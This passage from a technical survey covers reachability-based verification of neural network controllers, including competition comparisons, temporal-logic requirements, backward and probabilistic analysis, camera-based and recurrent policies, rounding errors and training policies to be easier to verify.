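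The immrax result for attitude control is unclear. Sasaki and colleagues mark the requirement as falsified in their results table but write in the text that immrax verified it. The same mismatch appears in the 2025 edition, where Manzanas Lopez and colleagues also write that immrax found counterexamples. The benchmark description may have caused the confusion, because it gives the requirement as avoiding an unsafe set and then says the aim is to show that this requirement "does not hold". Until someone resolves this, only the pendulum is good evidence that continuous feedback can reverse a verdict.

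### How fair are the comparisons?

Running the tools on shared hardware makes the comparison fairer, but their reported times are still not directly comparable. CROWN-Reach analyses pieces of a problem in parallel, while JuliaReach analysed its 240 pieces of the TORA problem one after another, although its developers note that they could have run them in parallel. The published server specification lists no graphics processor, so the competition results may also understate the performance of CROWN-Reach and immrax on the hardware they were designed to use.

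The developers also tune their tools by hand. CORA's team adjusted the tool's parameters for every benchmark to balance precision against time. JuliaReach's error tolerance ranges from 10⁻⁹ for the pendulums to 0.5 for docking, and its developers choose how many pieces to split each dimension into. The times in the tables cover only the final run and exclude the time an expert spent finding settings that worked.

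This matters to anyone with a new policy, because they can't look up the right settings for it. In the 2024 edition, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues proposed an "out of the box" comparison, with unseen benchmarks and no tuning. The 2026 competition instead used the same suite for a second year. That makes progress easier to follow, but also gives developers more time to adapt their tools to these problems.

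Tuning can have a large effect. CORA's time on the quadrotor fell from 215 s in 2024 to 30 s in 2025, when its team reported adjusting the parameters for every benchmark. CORA also went from "unknown" to "verified" on the standard navigation policy that year, with the help of recursive splitting. The published results don't show how much of these improvements came from better algorithms and how much from better settings.

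Comparisons can also be skewed when researchers run their competitors' tools, because they know their own tool best. Akinwande and colleagues therefore checked their settings against each tool's competition scripts. They found that they had been running CORA with a single default configuration, while its developers tune it for each benchmark. Correcting this made CORA's sets smaller but did not change its verdicts. They also gave immrax the same split of the unicycle's heading that CLIPPER uses.

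On cruise control, CORA crashed partway through the discrete-time run with the zonotope size limit from its own script, so Akinwande and colleagues lowered the limit. CORA then took 60 s, compared with 3 s in the competition. The computers and plant models also differed, so this gap doesn't directly measure the effect of the lower limit. CROWN-Reach has no discrete-time mode, and the researchers had to replace its plant solver. Its low score therefore reflects their adapted version more than the tool its developers entered.

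Even a benchmark's definition can vary. For the TORA problem with a sigmoid policy, the competition reports give the action as 11 times the network's output. In 2024, CROWN-Reach's developers noted that the competition used 22 times the output minus 11, and Akinwande and colleagues also use this formula. If the network's output lies between 0 and 1, as a sigmoid's does, the action under the reports' formula would never be negative, so the policy could push in only one direction.

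Benchmarks also change while keeping their names. The single pendulum's maximum initial angle was 1.2 in 2023 and is now 1.175, and the organisers changed three specifications in 2024. Sasaki and colleagues suggest a standard file format for the plant, policy and requirement, which would make such differences easier to notice.

Tools record partial successes inconsistently. In 2024, JuliaReach's table listed the reduced quadrotor and docking problems as verified. Since 2025, it has listed both as "unknown", although the text still reports the proofs for the same reduced sets. CORA's table marks CartPole as verified, with an asterisk for the smaller initial set. Counting only the verdicts would wrongly suggest that JuliaReach had become worse and that CORA had solved the full CartPole problem.

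Finally, many of the official initial sets are small. In the attitude control problem, each of the six variables has a range of only 0.01. Covering ranges of 0.1 with boxes of this size would take a million boxes, or about 37 days on the competition server at CROWN-Reach's 3.2 s per box. The tools may well handle larger boxes, since Xie and Alanwar could enlarge the initial set of one TORA problem more than a hundredfold. The competition tests one fixed size per problem, so a "verified" result doesn't show how close the tool was to failing.

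## Which requirements does reachability leave unchecked?

In the competition problems, a policy must reach or avoid certain states within a few seconds, starting from any state in one small box. A user may also want the policy to behave well for as long as the system runs or to do several things in a certain order, and may want to know in which states it is safe to switch the policy on. Reachability tools can handle some of these requirements with extra work, but not all.

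### Four classes of requirement

Linear temporal logic extends ordinary logic with operators for time. The formula □p means that p holds now and at every later step, and ◇p means that p holds now or at some later step. Manganaris and colleagues sort requirements by a hierarchy that goes back to Manna and Pnueli in 1990. The table adapts their office robot to four of its classes:

| Class | Form | Robot example | What a finite run can show |
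| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety | □p | Never enter the conference room while it is busy | That the requirement fails |
| Guarantee | ◇p | Visit the break room at least once | That the requirement holds |
| Obligation | Safety and guarantee formulas joined by "and" or "or" | Visit the break room and never enter the busy conference room | Depends on the combination |
| Recurrence | □◇p | Keep returning to the charger for ever | Neither |

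A reach-avoid specification is an obligation, and Manganaris and colleagues place reachability methods in this class. In practice, the tools check a version with a horizon of T steps, where "always" and "eventually" refer only to steps 0 to T. The enclosures E(0) to E(T) therefore contain all the states relevant to the check.

Reachability analysis over a finite horizon cannot settle whether a system satisfies a recurrence requirement, which says that it must keep returning to a given set of states forever. A robot that has returned to its charger fifty times may never return again, and one that has not returned yet may still do so. Discrete abstractions avoid this problem because their graphs are finite, so any long enough run must repeat a state. In a continuous state space, a run may never visit the same state twice.

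Pure recurrence is often not quite what the user wants, because it allows gaps of any length between visits, during which the battery could run flat. Manganaris and colleagues also point out that a robot can satisfy it by staying at the charger permanently. A more useful requirement might be that the robot is never away from the charger for more than ten minutes during an eight-hour shift. A finite computation can check this because the requirement covers a limited period.

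### Getting past the horizon

A finite computation can sometimes prove a result for all time, because the loop x(k+1) = g(x(k)) follows the same rule at every step. Suppose E(k) lies inside an earlier enclosure E(j). Every run is then back in E(j) at step k, so the enclosures from step j to step k also cover the next k − j steps, and every later block of the same length. If neither the enclosures up to step k nor the tubes between them touch the unsafe set, the loop is safe for all time.

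This argument can even prove recurrence. If one of the enclosures from E(j) to E(k−1) lies entirely in the charger's area, every run visits the charger once every k − j steps. But this condition is demanding, because all the runs have to be in that area at the same step.

Precision also affects whether reachability can prove that the state stays within a bound forever. In the one-dimensional loop from the earlier sections, the zonotope method takes the interval ±1 to ±0.75 in one step. The new interval lies inside the old one, so this single step proves that the state never leaves ±1. With the box method, the interval for the same loop grows from ±1 to ±1.5 and keeps growing, so the method never proves this.

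The argument also requires each enclosure to contain all successors of the states in the previous one. Some tools reduce error by computing E(k) directly from the initial set, so E(k) may not contain the successors of unreachable states in E(j). These tools have to restart the analysis from E(j). Some loops never return to an earlier enclosure. In the cruise control problem, both cars' positions keep increasing as they drive forward, so the analysis would have to track the distance between them instead.

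The alternative is to find an invariant set, a set S that no run leaves once it is inside. If S contains the initial set and no unsafe states, checking that g maps S into itself proves safety for all time. This takes only one step of analysis, but the step has to cover all of S, which may be much larger than the initial set. Finding S is a separate problem, and barrier functions, described earlier, are one way to solve it.

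*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) divides verification into a proof about the plant and a check of the network. For example, suppose a car is driving towards a wall and every 0.1 s either brakes at 5 m/s² or accelerates at 2 m/s². Let S be the set of states from which the car can still stop in time. At 20 m/s it needs 40 m to stop. If it accelerates for one more period, it travels 2 m and then needs 40.8 m to stop, so it may accelerate only if the wall is at least about 42.8 m away.

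An engineer can prove, without looking at any network, that every policy obeying this rule keeps the car in S. A network verifier then searches S for a state in which the trained policy breaks the rule. If there is none, the car never hits the wall, however long it drives. Checking the network alone is enough because the rule already accounts for the car's dynamics. But an expert has to supply the rule and the invariant set S, and a safe policy that breaks the rule fails the check.

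*Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) also relies on invariants. So does the 58-hour proof mentioned earlier, in which Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) showed that a planar quadrotor never leaves a certain set.

### Requirements with deadlines and order

Signal temporal logic, or STL, adds numbers to these formulas. Its basic statements are inequalities about the state, such as D_rel − D_safe ≥ 0, and its operators have time limits. With time in minutes, the charger requirement for an eight-hour shift becomes

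□[0,480] ◇[0,10] (the robot is at the charger).

An STL formula also has a margin, called its robustness, which is positive if a run satisfies the formula and negative if the run violates it. For an inequality, the margin is the difference between the two sides. "And" and "always" take the smallest of the margins they cover, while "or" and "eventually" take the largest. If a car's distance exceeds the safe distance by 15 m, 12 m and 14 m at three moments, the margin of "always at least the safe distance" is 12 m.

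Hashemi, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to the Verification of Temporal Logic Properties*, turn the formula into a neural network. This is possible because ReLUs can compute both operations:

max(a, b) = a + relu(b − a), and min(a, b) = a − relu(a − b).

If the plant and the policy are ReLU networks too, they can be combined with the formula's network into one large ReLU network. It contains a copy of the plant and the policy for each step, followed by the network for the formula, and maps the initial state to the margin. Standard verification methods for ReLU networks can then check whether any initial state gives a negative margin.

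Another approach, used in *Uncertainty Removal in Verification of Nonlinear Systems against Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) for nonlinear systems with bounded disturbances, is to evaluate the formula on the enclosures themselves. This is difficult when only part of an enclosure satisfies a statement. Suppose the robot must pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, and some runs go each way. Every run satisfies the formula, but neither alternative is true of the whole set. The network built by Hashemi and colleagues avoids this problem because it computes the margin for each run separately.

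Their method has several limits:

- The plant has to be a ReLU network. Most plants are not, so a user would have to train a network to imitate the plant, and the proof would then cover only the imitation.
- The combined network grows with the horizon and with the formula. If the robot's position is available once a minute, the charger formula takes the maximum over 11 values in each of 481 windows and then the minimum of the results. Computed window by window, that adds at least 5,290 ReLUs to those of the plant and policy.
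- The time limits have to be finite, so recurrence remains out of reach.

For other activation functions, Hashemi and colleagues use the closed loop's Lipschitz constant L, which here limits how fast the margin can change with the initial state. They sample the initial set densely. If every sampled margin is at least m and every initial state is within m/L of a sample, no margin is negative. With m = 0.5 and L = 10, the samples have to be within 0.05 of every initial state. If each variable ranges over an interval of length 1, a grid needs ten points per variable, or 10,000 points for four variables and a trillion for twelve. The guarantee also depends on having a valid upper bound on L.

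### A speed limit that depends on distance

A requirement can be simple in its timing and still be hard to check. In the docking benchmark described by Sasaki and colleagues, a spacecraft approaches a passive one. Its position relative to the target is (sx, sy) and its velocity is (vx, vy). For 40 s it must obey

√(vx² + vy²) ≤ 0.2 + 2n·√(sx² + sy²), with n = 0.001027.

This is an ordinary safety requirement, and the plant is linear. But the speed limit falls as the spacecraft gets closer, so the set of safe states does not have flat sides, and the short sum that checks a flat-sided requirement on a zonotope is not enough. The tool also has to enclose two square roots, which adds error. If it bounds the highest speed and the shortest distance separately, it ignores how speed and distance are related.

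Little error is acceptable, because the speed in the worst corner of the initial set is less than 2% below the limit. The initial positions range from 70 to 106 in each coordinate and the velocities from −0.28 to 0.28. According to the equations, a spacecraft that heads straight for the target from the worst corner without using its thrusters exceeds the limit after about 11 s, so a proof has to show that the policy brakes in time.

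JuliaReach proved a version with half the range of velocities, where the highest initial speed is 0.198. This is just under the constant 0.2 in the formula, so the spacecraft starts within the limit at any distance. Halving the range largely removes what makes the requirement unusual.

Sasaki and colleagues say docking remains unsolved because of the nonlinear requirement, but the individual results only partly support this. CORA's enclosure exploded over the 40 s, and a set that large would probably violate a flat-sided speed limit too. The tools have to approximate the policy's two layers of 256 tanh neurons over position ranges of 36 m, which alone could explain the explosion. Running the same loop with a flat-sided limit would help to separate the two causes.

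### From which states is the policy safe?

A forward proof covers only the chosen initial set. An operator deciding whether to hand control to the policy in a state outside that set has to run a new analysis. Backward analysis instead starts from the unsafe set or the goal and works back to the earlier states that lead there.

With disturbances, one state can have many successors. Akinwande and colleagues therefore define two backward sets for a target X and a number of steps t:

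- The may-reach set contains the states from which at least one possible run is in X after t steps.
- The must-reach set contains the states from which every possible run is in X after t steps.

For example, let x(k+1) = 0.5·x(k) + d, with a disturbance d between −0.1 and 0.1, and let X be [−0.2, 0.2]. The loop can reach 0.2 from x = 0.6 if d = −0.1, so the may-reach set for one step is [−0.6, 0.6]. The must-reach set is only [−0.2, 0.2], because the worst disturbance puts the next state outside X from any state outside that set.

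To prove safety, a tool needs an over-approximation of the may-reach set of the unsafe states, because if it left out a state, it could classify a dangerous state as safe. To prove that the loop reaches its goal, it needs an under-approximation of the goal's must-reach set, because an extra state could be one from which the loop misses the goal. Without disturbances, the exact may-reach and must-reach sets of a given target are the same, but the approximations still have to err in opposite directions.

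Computing either set is difficult because a network is hard to invert. A ReLU maps every negative input to zero, so an output of zero could come from any input that is zero or negative. The set of inputs that produce a small set of actions may therefore be unbounded or consist of many separate pieces. In January 2026, Akinwande and colleagues wrote that no scalable algorithm could compute the predecessors of a set directly.

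Tools usually avoid inverting the network by writing down the equations that lead from one state to the next, requiring the next state to be in the target, and solving for the earlier state. This works only if they have a range for the earlier state in advance. Forward analysis starts from a small box, in which many neurons have inputs of only one sign. Backward analysis may have to start from the whole region in which the system operates, where many more neurons can have inputs of either sign and the bounds on the plant are looser.

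Hybrid zonotopes can represent these equations exactly for ReLU networks. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* builds a set of pairs, each containing an initial state and the state it leads to after t steps. For the loop x(k+1) = 0.5·x(k), the one-step pairs have the form (x, 0.5x). The method computes forward reachable states by restricting the first entry to the initial set and taking the matching values of the second. It computes backward reachable states by restricting the second entry to the target and taking the matching values of the first, so a target of [0.1, 0.2] gives the earlier states [0.2, 0.4].

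The loops in this work have no disturbances, so an exact backward set can be used to check both safety and reaching a goal. A faster version that relaxes some neurons gives an over-approximation, which works only for safety. Every undecided neuron still makes the description longer, and the pairs must cover the whole operating region. The paper therefore recommends forward analysis for proving safety and uses backward sets mainly to find the initial states that cause a violation.

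Its main example is a small system of two carts connected by springs and dampers, with four state variables. Recurrent networks with four and eight memory units stand in for the plant and the policy. The analysis covers states up to step 5, where the forward analysis had only nine undecided neurons.

### FaBRIC: working from both ends

FaBRIC, which Akinwande and colleagues presented in March 2026, combines forward and backward analysis. It divides a horizon of T steps into F forward steps and B backward steps. To prove safety, it checks that no forward enclosure intersects the unsafe set and that the last one also does not intersect any may-reach set for up to B steps. To prove that the loop reaches its goal, it checks that the last forward enclosure lies inside the under-approximated must-reach set for B steps. All the runs then reach the goal at the same step, which is more than a reach-avoid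 specification requires.

The over-approximation comes from an algorithm called DRiPy:

1. Take the whole operating region as the range of the earlier state.
2. Bound the plant and the network over this range, and encode them as a mixed-integer program.
3. Find the smallest and largest value of each state variable from which the loop can enter the target. These values form a box.
4. Use the box as the new range and repeat. The smaller range gives tighter bounds, which give a smaller box.

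In the experiments, DRiPy stopped when a round reduced the volume by less than about 1%, or after ten rounds.

The under-approximation starts from this box and looks for a smaller one inside it. The most successful variant, CRISP, samples points and keeps those whose possible successors all land in the target. It then fits the largest box it can into the convex hull of these points. The hull may contain other points that can miss the target, so a forward analysis must confirm that the whole box leads into the target. If this check fails, CRISP repeats the search inside the rejected box.

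Akinwande and colleagues tested the method on discrete-time versions of three competition problems. For each one they trained three ReLU policies, with half, the same and twice as many neurons as the original. The table compares the over-approximations with those of an earlier tool, HyBReach-MILP, over five backward steps with the middle-sized policies:

| Problem | HyBReach-MILP | DRiPy, one round | DRiPy, repeated |
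| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TORA | 1.1 s, volume 0.14 | 2.6 s, volume 0.16 | 5.2 s, volume 0.041 |
| Unicycle | 4,981 s, volume 1,700 | 55 s, volume 151 | 125 s, volume 42 |
| Attitude control | 1,903 s, volume 373,000 | 91 s, volume 25,700 | 1,060 s, volume 125 |

Part of the difference arises because HyBReach-MILP often hit the time limit and returned looser bounds. DRiPy's sets are still large. A six-dimensional box with a volume of 125 has sides of about 2.2 on average, whereas no side of the unsafe set in the competition's attitude problem is longer than 0.2.

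For the under-approximations, CRISP was compared with a tool called BURNS. On TORA, BURNS found larger sets but did not confirm them with a forward analysis. It found no usable set on the two harder problems. CRISP succeeded on all nine policies, although it took about an hour and a half on each of the attitude policies.

The main comparison is between FaBRIC and its forward method used alone. One forward run checks both parts of a reach-avoid specification, but FaBRIC needs a separate run for each, so forward analysis should be compared with the last column. The times are again for the middle-sized policies.

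| Problem | Forward + backward steps | Forward alone | FaBRIC, reach | FaBRIC, avoid | FaBRIC, both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TORA | 15 + 5 | 2.2 s | 10.1 s | 6.6 s | 16.7 s |
| Unicycle | 47 + 3 | 1,158 s | 261 s | 260 s | 521 s |
| Attitude control | 8 + 2 | 5,823 s | 7,350 s | 3,459 s | 10,808 s |

FaBRIC is therefore faster for the full specification only on the unicycle, where the speedup rises to 3.7 times with the largest policy. On attitude control, it saves time if the user needs only the avoid part. On TORA, the forward analysis is so quick that the backward steps add time.

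The unicycle result is surprising because FaBRIC replaces only the last three of 50 steps. Those steps probably took most of the time in the forward-only run, which combines up to ten steps in one mixed-integer program. Using shorter programs for the last steps might have saved some of that time without backward analysis. The forward method is also slow. By contrast, CORA took 13 s on a unicycle problem in the CLIPPER comparison, although with a different policy.

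FaBRIC still proves a result for one initial set. Its backward sets do not depend on that set, so a user could reuse them with another initial set, but they cover only the last two to five steps. A tool would have to continue the backward analysis for all 50 steps to find every state from which the unicycle policy is safe for that long, and the boxes are already loose after five.

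## Which systems and policies do these methods exclude?

Even when a requirement has the right form, these methods may be unable to verify it because of the system or the policy. The standard analysis needs equations for the plant, a bound on every disturbance, and a small policy that has no memory and reads the exact state. Researchers have tried to relax each of these conditions, but so far they have usually had to accept a weaker guarantee or a much smaller example.

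### Plants without exact equations

Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024) point out in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* that no current reachability toolbox supports the complicated dynamics common in deep reinforcement learning, such as those of MuJoCo, a physics simulator popular for walking and hopping robots.

More often, engineers have equations that are only roughly right, and they can account for the error by adding a bounded disturbance. Suppose a plant approximately follows x(k+1) = 0.5·x(k), and three measurements from x = 1 give next states of 0.47, 0.52 and 0.56. The model x(k+1) = 0.5·x(k) + w, with w between −0.06 and 0.06, allows all three.

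*Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a safety proof to carry over from such a model to the real system. The model must be reachset-conformant, meaning that its reachable set contains the real system's reachable set at every time step in every possible test case.

Nobody can compute the reachable set of a real machine, though, so engineers can check conformance for the runs they have recorded but cannot prove it in general. In the example, a fourth measurement of 0.57 would refute the model. The verifier's enclosures must also be at least as loose as those used in the conformance check. Otherwise, the model may have covered the measurements only because of slack that the verifier does not add.

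Two papers from November 2026 extend the approach. Earlier methods required linear models or a particular reachability algorithm, but *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (2026) handles any twice continuously differentiable model, which includes plant models built from tanh neurons but not ones built from ReLUs. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) lets engineers identify a conformant model for each component of a system separately and then combine them.

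### How a probabilistic guarantee differs from a proof

Because data cannot cover every case, statistical methods attach a probability to the result. Many use conformal prediction, which turns past prediction errors into a bound on the next one.

Suppose engineers compare a learned model's predictions of how a system will move with 19 recorded runs. If a new run comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 20, so it exceeds all 19 recorded errors with a probability of at most 1/20. The largest recorded error therefore bounds the new error with a probability of at least 95%. Widening the predicted states by that amount gives a reachable set that contains the new run with the same probability.

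The number of runs needed depends on how the method treats time. If it bounds each of 50 steps separately, the failure probabilities can add up, so each step must fail at most 0.1% of the time, which requires 999 runs. If it instead records only the largest error in each run, 19 runs are again enough. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) considers both step-by-step bounds and a more efficient bound on the whole time series.

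Its safety bound accounts for uncertainty about the starting state, errors in the learned model, and the finite number of sampled starting states. As an invented example, suppose the analysis finds no problem from any of 1,000 random starting states. Engineers can then be 95% confident that the analysis would find none from at least 99.7% of starting states. If the model's error bound holds 95% of the time, a run is safe with probability at least 0.997 × 0.95, or about 94.7%.

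That calculation requires the error bound to hold 95% of the time from every individual starting state, and the paper's theorem assumes that it does. Ordinary conformal prediction guarantees the 95% rate only on average over starting states, so the failures could all come from one small region of the initial set.

The 95% is also an average over possible data sets. With only 19 runs, there is a 13.5% chance that the true rate is below 90%. "Probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantees add a second number, the confidence that the data set was not misleading. The engineers in the example would need 59 runs to be 95% confident that the true rate is at least 95%. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) gives such guarantees, and *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) compares several of them.

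Even a correct probabilistic guarantee allows failures that a proof would exclude. A car with a 95% guarantee could fail 50 times in 1,000 encounters without contradicting it. A sample of a few thousand runs would almost certainly contain no failures as rare as some of the ACAS Xu collisions. The guarantee also applies only while new runs come from the same distribution as the sampled ones. Retraining the policy can break this condition, because the new policy may steer the plant into states that the data never covered.

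### Policies that see through a camera

A camera-based policy receives an image, and the image depends on the weather and surroundings as well as the state. No equation describes every image a camera could record from a given position, so a reachability tool cannot compute the set of images that a set of states could produce.

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) replaces the camera with a neural network trained to generate an image from the state and a few latent variables, which represent variation in the surroundings. This network and the policy are joined into a single network that maps states to actions, and ordinary tools can analyse it. In the paper's example of a taxiing aircraft, the image has 128 values, but the combined network's only inputs are the aircraft's offset from the centreline, its heading error and the latent variables.

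Cai and colleagues made this approach more precise by keeping the link between state and action and by analysing several periods together. They started the taxiing aircraft up to 10 m from the centreline and up to 10 degrees off course. The reachable set stopped changing after 22 to 26 s, depending on the method, so the result holds for all later times for the generated images.

They also analysed an emergency braking system with much larger networks. In one version, the generator and the policy together have 22 convolutional layers and two self-attention layers, the defining component of transformers. By analysing three periods at a time, they proved 5,707 of 10,000 cells safe. Simulations found unsafe runs from another 3,517, leaving 7.8% undecided.

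These results cover only the images that the generator can produce, and Cai and colleagues state that the results do not guarantee safety in the real world. The generator for the braking system has four latent variables, each limited to ±0.01, so the analysis covers little variation around the typical image at each distance. Wider latent ranges, sharper images and more state variables would require methods that scale better.

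*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) trains an image generator to match the camera only in what affects the policy's actions. If changing a cloud in the background does not change the steering, the generator does not have to reproduce that cloud accurately. This is easier than matching every pixel, but the match is still approximate, and the reachability analysis still runs on the generated images.

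Covering the real camera requires a bound on the remaining error, and that bound usually comes from data. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) combines reachability analysis with conformal bounds that vary with the state. Varying the bounds makes sense because distance estimates from a camera may be accurate up close and poor from far away. However, using conformal bounds makes the overall guarantee probabilistic.

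### Measurements with a bounded error

Lin and colleagues avoid modelling images altogether. They assume that the policy receives the true state x plus an error e from a known range, whatever camera or estimator the system uses. The closed loop is then

x′ = f(x, π(x + e), d),

where d is the disturbance, and the Hamilton-Jacobi solver takes the worst combination of d and e at every state.

For a neural policy, finding the worst measurement error e exactly is difficult. A network verifier therefore bounds the range of actions the policy could take at each grid point, and the solver assumes the worst action in that range. This is sound but pessimistic. However, each range is computed for a single true state, so only the measurement error widens it, whereas in set propagation the range must also cover the actions for all the other states in the set.

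The one-dimensional loop from the earlier sections, x(k+1) = x(k) + 0.5·π(x(k)) with π(x) = −x, shows the effect of such an error. If the policy receives x + e instead of x, with e between −0.1 and 0.1, the next state is 0.5·x − 0.5·e. The state may no longer converge to zero, but it ends up within ±0.1. If it starts within ±0.2, a requirement to stay in that range would still hold, but a requirement to settle within ±0.05 would not.

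When a method assumes a bounded error, the hard part in practice is choosing the bound. Lin and colleagues argue that the assumption loses no generality, because engineers can always choose a bound large enough to contain every error that occurs in use. In their taxiing example, a neural network estimates the aircraft's offset and heading from the images of a wing-mounted camera, and a network like this can be badly wrong on an unfamiliar image. A bound that covers every such case may be too wide for the analysis to prove anything, and a bound taken from test images is again statistical.

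### Policies with memory

A feedforward policy returns the same action whenever it reads the same state. A recurrent policy also keeps a list of hidden values h from one step to the next. In the simplest case, it updates them by

h(k) = relu(W·h(k−1) + V·x(k) + b),

where training determines W, V and b. The plant's state alone no longer determines what happens next, so the reachable set must contain pairs of states and hidden values. Eight memory units add eight dimensions.

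A tool must also track how the policy's memory relates to the current state. Suppose a policy remembers the last position and subtracts it from the current one to estimate speed. If positions lie in [−1, 1] and change by at most 0.1 per step, the difference lies within ±0.1. A tool that treats the two positions as independent can only bound the difference within ±2.

*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* preserves this relation exactly for ReLU networks. At every layer and step, the method builds a hybrid zonotope of pairs, each containing the hidden values from the previous step and the values arriving from the layer below. Both parts of a pair share the factors of the initial state, so the method combines only values from the same run. Earlier methods either unrolled the recurrent network into a feedforward network that grows with every step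 or replaced it with a smaller approximation whose errors accumulate.

The exact method also becomes harder at later time steps. In the paper's example with two carts, the number of undecided neurons rises from three at step 2 to nine at step 5, which allows at most 512 combinations of signs. If the number kept rising by two per step, step 50 would have about 99 undecided neurons and up to 6 × 10²⁹ combinations.

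The analysis also assumes that all hidden values start at zero. It therefore covers a policy that has just been switched on, but not one that is already running with nonzero hidden values. The paper describes other starting values as an easy extension.

Even a very simple memory can cause difficulties. The VerticalCAS system stores its last advice to the pilot and uses it to select one of nine networks. Sasaki and colleagues report that neither CORA nor JuliaReach supports this directly, so both teams wrote special code for the benchmark.

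### Three kinds of size

The competition's policies are small. The one for spacecraft docking, for example, has about 67,600 parameters. A foundation model, which is a large network trained for many tasks, would be nearly 15,000 times as large if it had a billion parameters. Manganaris and colleagues describe a shift in robotics towards such models, and they note that the growth in complexity that made these policies useful also makes it hard to establish confidence in them.

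The number of neurons is a poor guide to difficulty on its own. Cai and colleagues settled most cells for a braking system with a transformer, which has only two state variables and linear dynamics. No tool in the competition has verified the much smaller docking policy for its full initial set. At least three quantities matter, and different techniques help with each:

| Quantity | Largest in the competition | What helps | What remains difficult |
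| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neurons | Under 1,000 | Linear bounds computed on graphics processors | Looser bounds in deep networks; exact methods can take exponential time |
| State variables | 12 | Zonotopes and similar sets instead of grids | Wide initial sets, because splitting every range multiplies the pieces exponentially |
| Control steps | 500 | Analysing several steps together; invariant sets | Errors that grow from step to step |

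A technique that helps with one quantity often makes another worse. For example, analysing several steps together multiplies the number of neurons. A foundation model that controls a robot with many joints through a camera for several minutes would be large in all three respects.

### Rounding errors in the deployed network

Verifiers usually treat a network as a function of real numbers, but a computer rounds the result of almost every operation, so the order of operations can change the output. In single precision, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 equals 0, because the computer cannot store 100,000,001 and rounds it down to 100,000,000. But (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 equals 1. The order can depend on the hardware and software, and on parallel processors it can change between runs.

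*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) concludes that the deployed network is mathematically different from the verified one. An attacker can exploit this by building a network that misbehaves only in certain deployment environments, and a verifier that analyses the real-valued network will not detect the misbehaviour. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic doesn't help unless the deployed network uses it too.

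For an ordinary network in a closed loop, the effect of rounding depends on how the policy turns the network's outputs into actions. If rounding changes the action by at most η, a reachability tool can treat it as one more disturbance. In the one-dimensional loop, the state then settles within ±η, so an error of a millionth is harmless. A collision avoidance system that follows the highest-scoring advice is more sensitive, because a tiny rounding error can change "climb" to "descend" when two scores are almost equal. The tool would then have to follow both possibilities.

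The additional disturbance also requires a proven value for η. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses a related problem for single networks, how to certify that small input changes do not alter the output when the network runs with rounding.

### Policies with a simpler structure

Instead of extending the tools to every policy, engineers can choose policies that are easier to analyse. Ferlez and Shoukry (2022), in *Polynomial-Time Reachability for LTI Systems with Two-Level Lattice Neural Network Controllers*, study ReLU networks with a fixed layout. A two-level lattice network computes several linear functions of the state, takes the minimum within each of several groups, and returns the largest of these minimums. For example,

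π(x) = max(−1, min(1, −x))

steers towards zero with an action limited to ±1. It uses the three linear functions −1, 1 and −x in two groups.

The active linear function can change only where two of the functions are equal, which limits the number of pieces. With 32 linear functions there are 496 pairs. For two state variables, each pair gives at most one line, and 496 lines divide the plane into at most 123,257 regions. The policy is linear in each region, so for a linear plant the tool can compute the exact next set one region at a time. For a ReLU network, by contrast, the general limit on the number of pieces doubles with each additional neuron.

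For a fixed number of state variables, the time for one step therefore grows only polynomially with the size of the network, but the exponent depends on that number. With six variables instead of two, the same 32 functions could produce about 20 trillion regions.

Ferlez and Shoukry also built a faster tool, L-TLLBox, which computes a tight box around the next set without listing all the regions. They tested it on 40 networks with 8 to 32 linear functions, using random linear plants with two state variables and a horizon of three steps. L-TLLBox finished all 40 problems, while NNV finished 11 within the four-day limit per problem. On those 11, L-TLLBox was 32 to 5,392 times faster, and its final boxes had 0.08 to 1.42 times the area of NNV's.

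Three steps are too few to show how the method handles wrapping, which probably matters because L-TLLBox starts each step from a new box. The restriction to linear plants also excludes most of the competition's problems.

Lattice networks can represent every function that an ordinary ReLU network can, so in principle the restriction excludes no policy. But it can make the network much larger, because a deep ReLU network can produce exponentially many linear pieces with few neurons, while a lattice network needs a separate linear function for each different piece. The polynomial-time bound is therefore most useful to engineers who train a lattice network from the start.

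### Training a policy for verification

Wendl and colleagues leave the structure of the network unchanged and alter its training. They build on a standard reinforcement learning method that trains two networks together. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the total future reward of an action. The simpler version of their method works as follows:

1. Replace the observed state s by a box that contains all states within a distance ε of it in each variable.
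2. Push this box through the actor as a zonotope, which gives a set of possible actions with centre c.
3. Adjust the actor to increase Q(s, c) − (η/ε)·Σ ln(width), where Q is the critic's estimate, the sum covers the widths of the action set in each direction, and η sets the strength of the penalty.

The first term rewards good actions, and the second makes the action set smaller. A second version also pushes the sets through the critic and penalises the spread of its estimates. In both versions, the penalty covers all measurements in the box at once, as well as the zonotope's approximation errors, whereas adversarial training exposes the policy to individual bad measurements.

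A linear policy u = −a·x shows why this makes verification easier. A measurement error of ±ε makes its action set 2aε wide, so the penalty favours a smaller a. In the one-dimensional loop, reducing a from 1 to 0.5 lowers the box enclosure's growth factor from 1.5 to 1.25 per step. Over ten steps, the enclosure then grows by a factor of about 9 instead of 58.

The competition's navigation benchmark tests the effect. Both of its policies have two hidden layers of 64 neurons, but the standard one comes from ordinary training and the robust one from set-based training. The table also gives the times from the experiments by Wendl and colleagues, which include NNV:

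| Tool | Wendl: standard | Wendl: set-based | Competition 2026: standard | Competition 2026: set-based |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CORA | 423 s | 2.0 s | 412 s | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 130 s | 21 s | 135 s | 22 s |
| JuliaReach | not verified | 4.5 s | not verified | 7.6 s |
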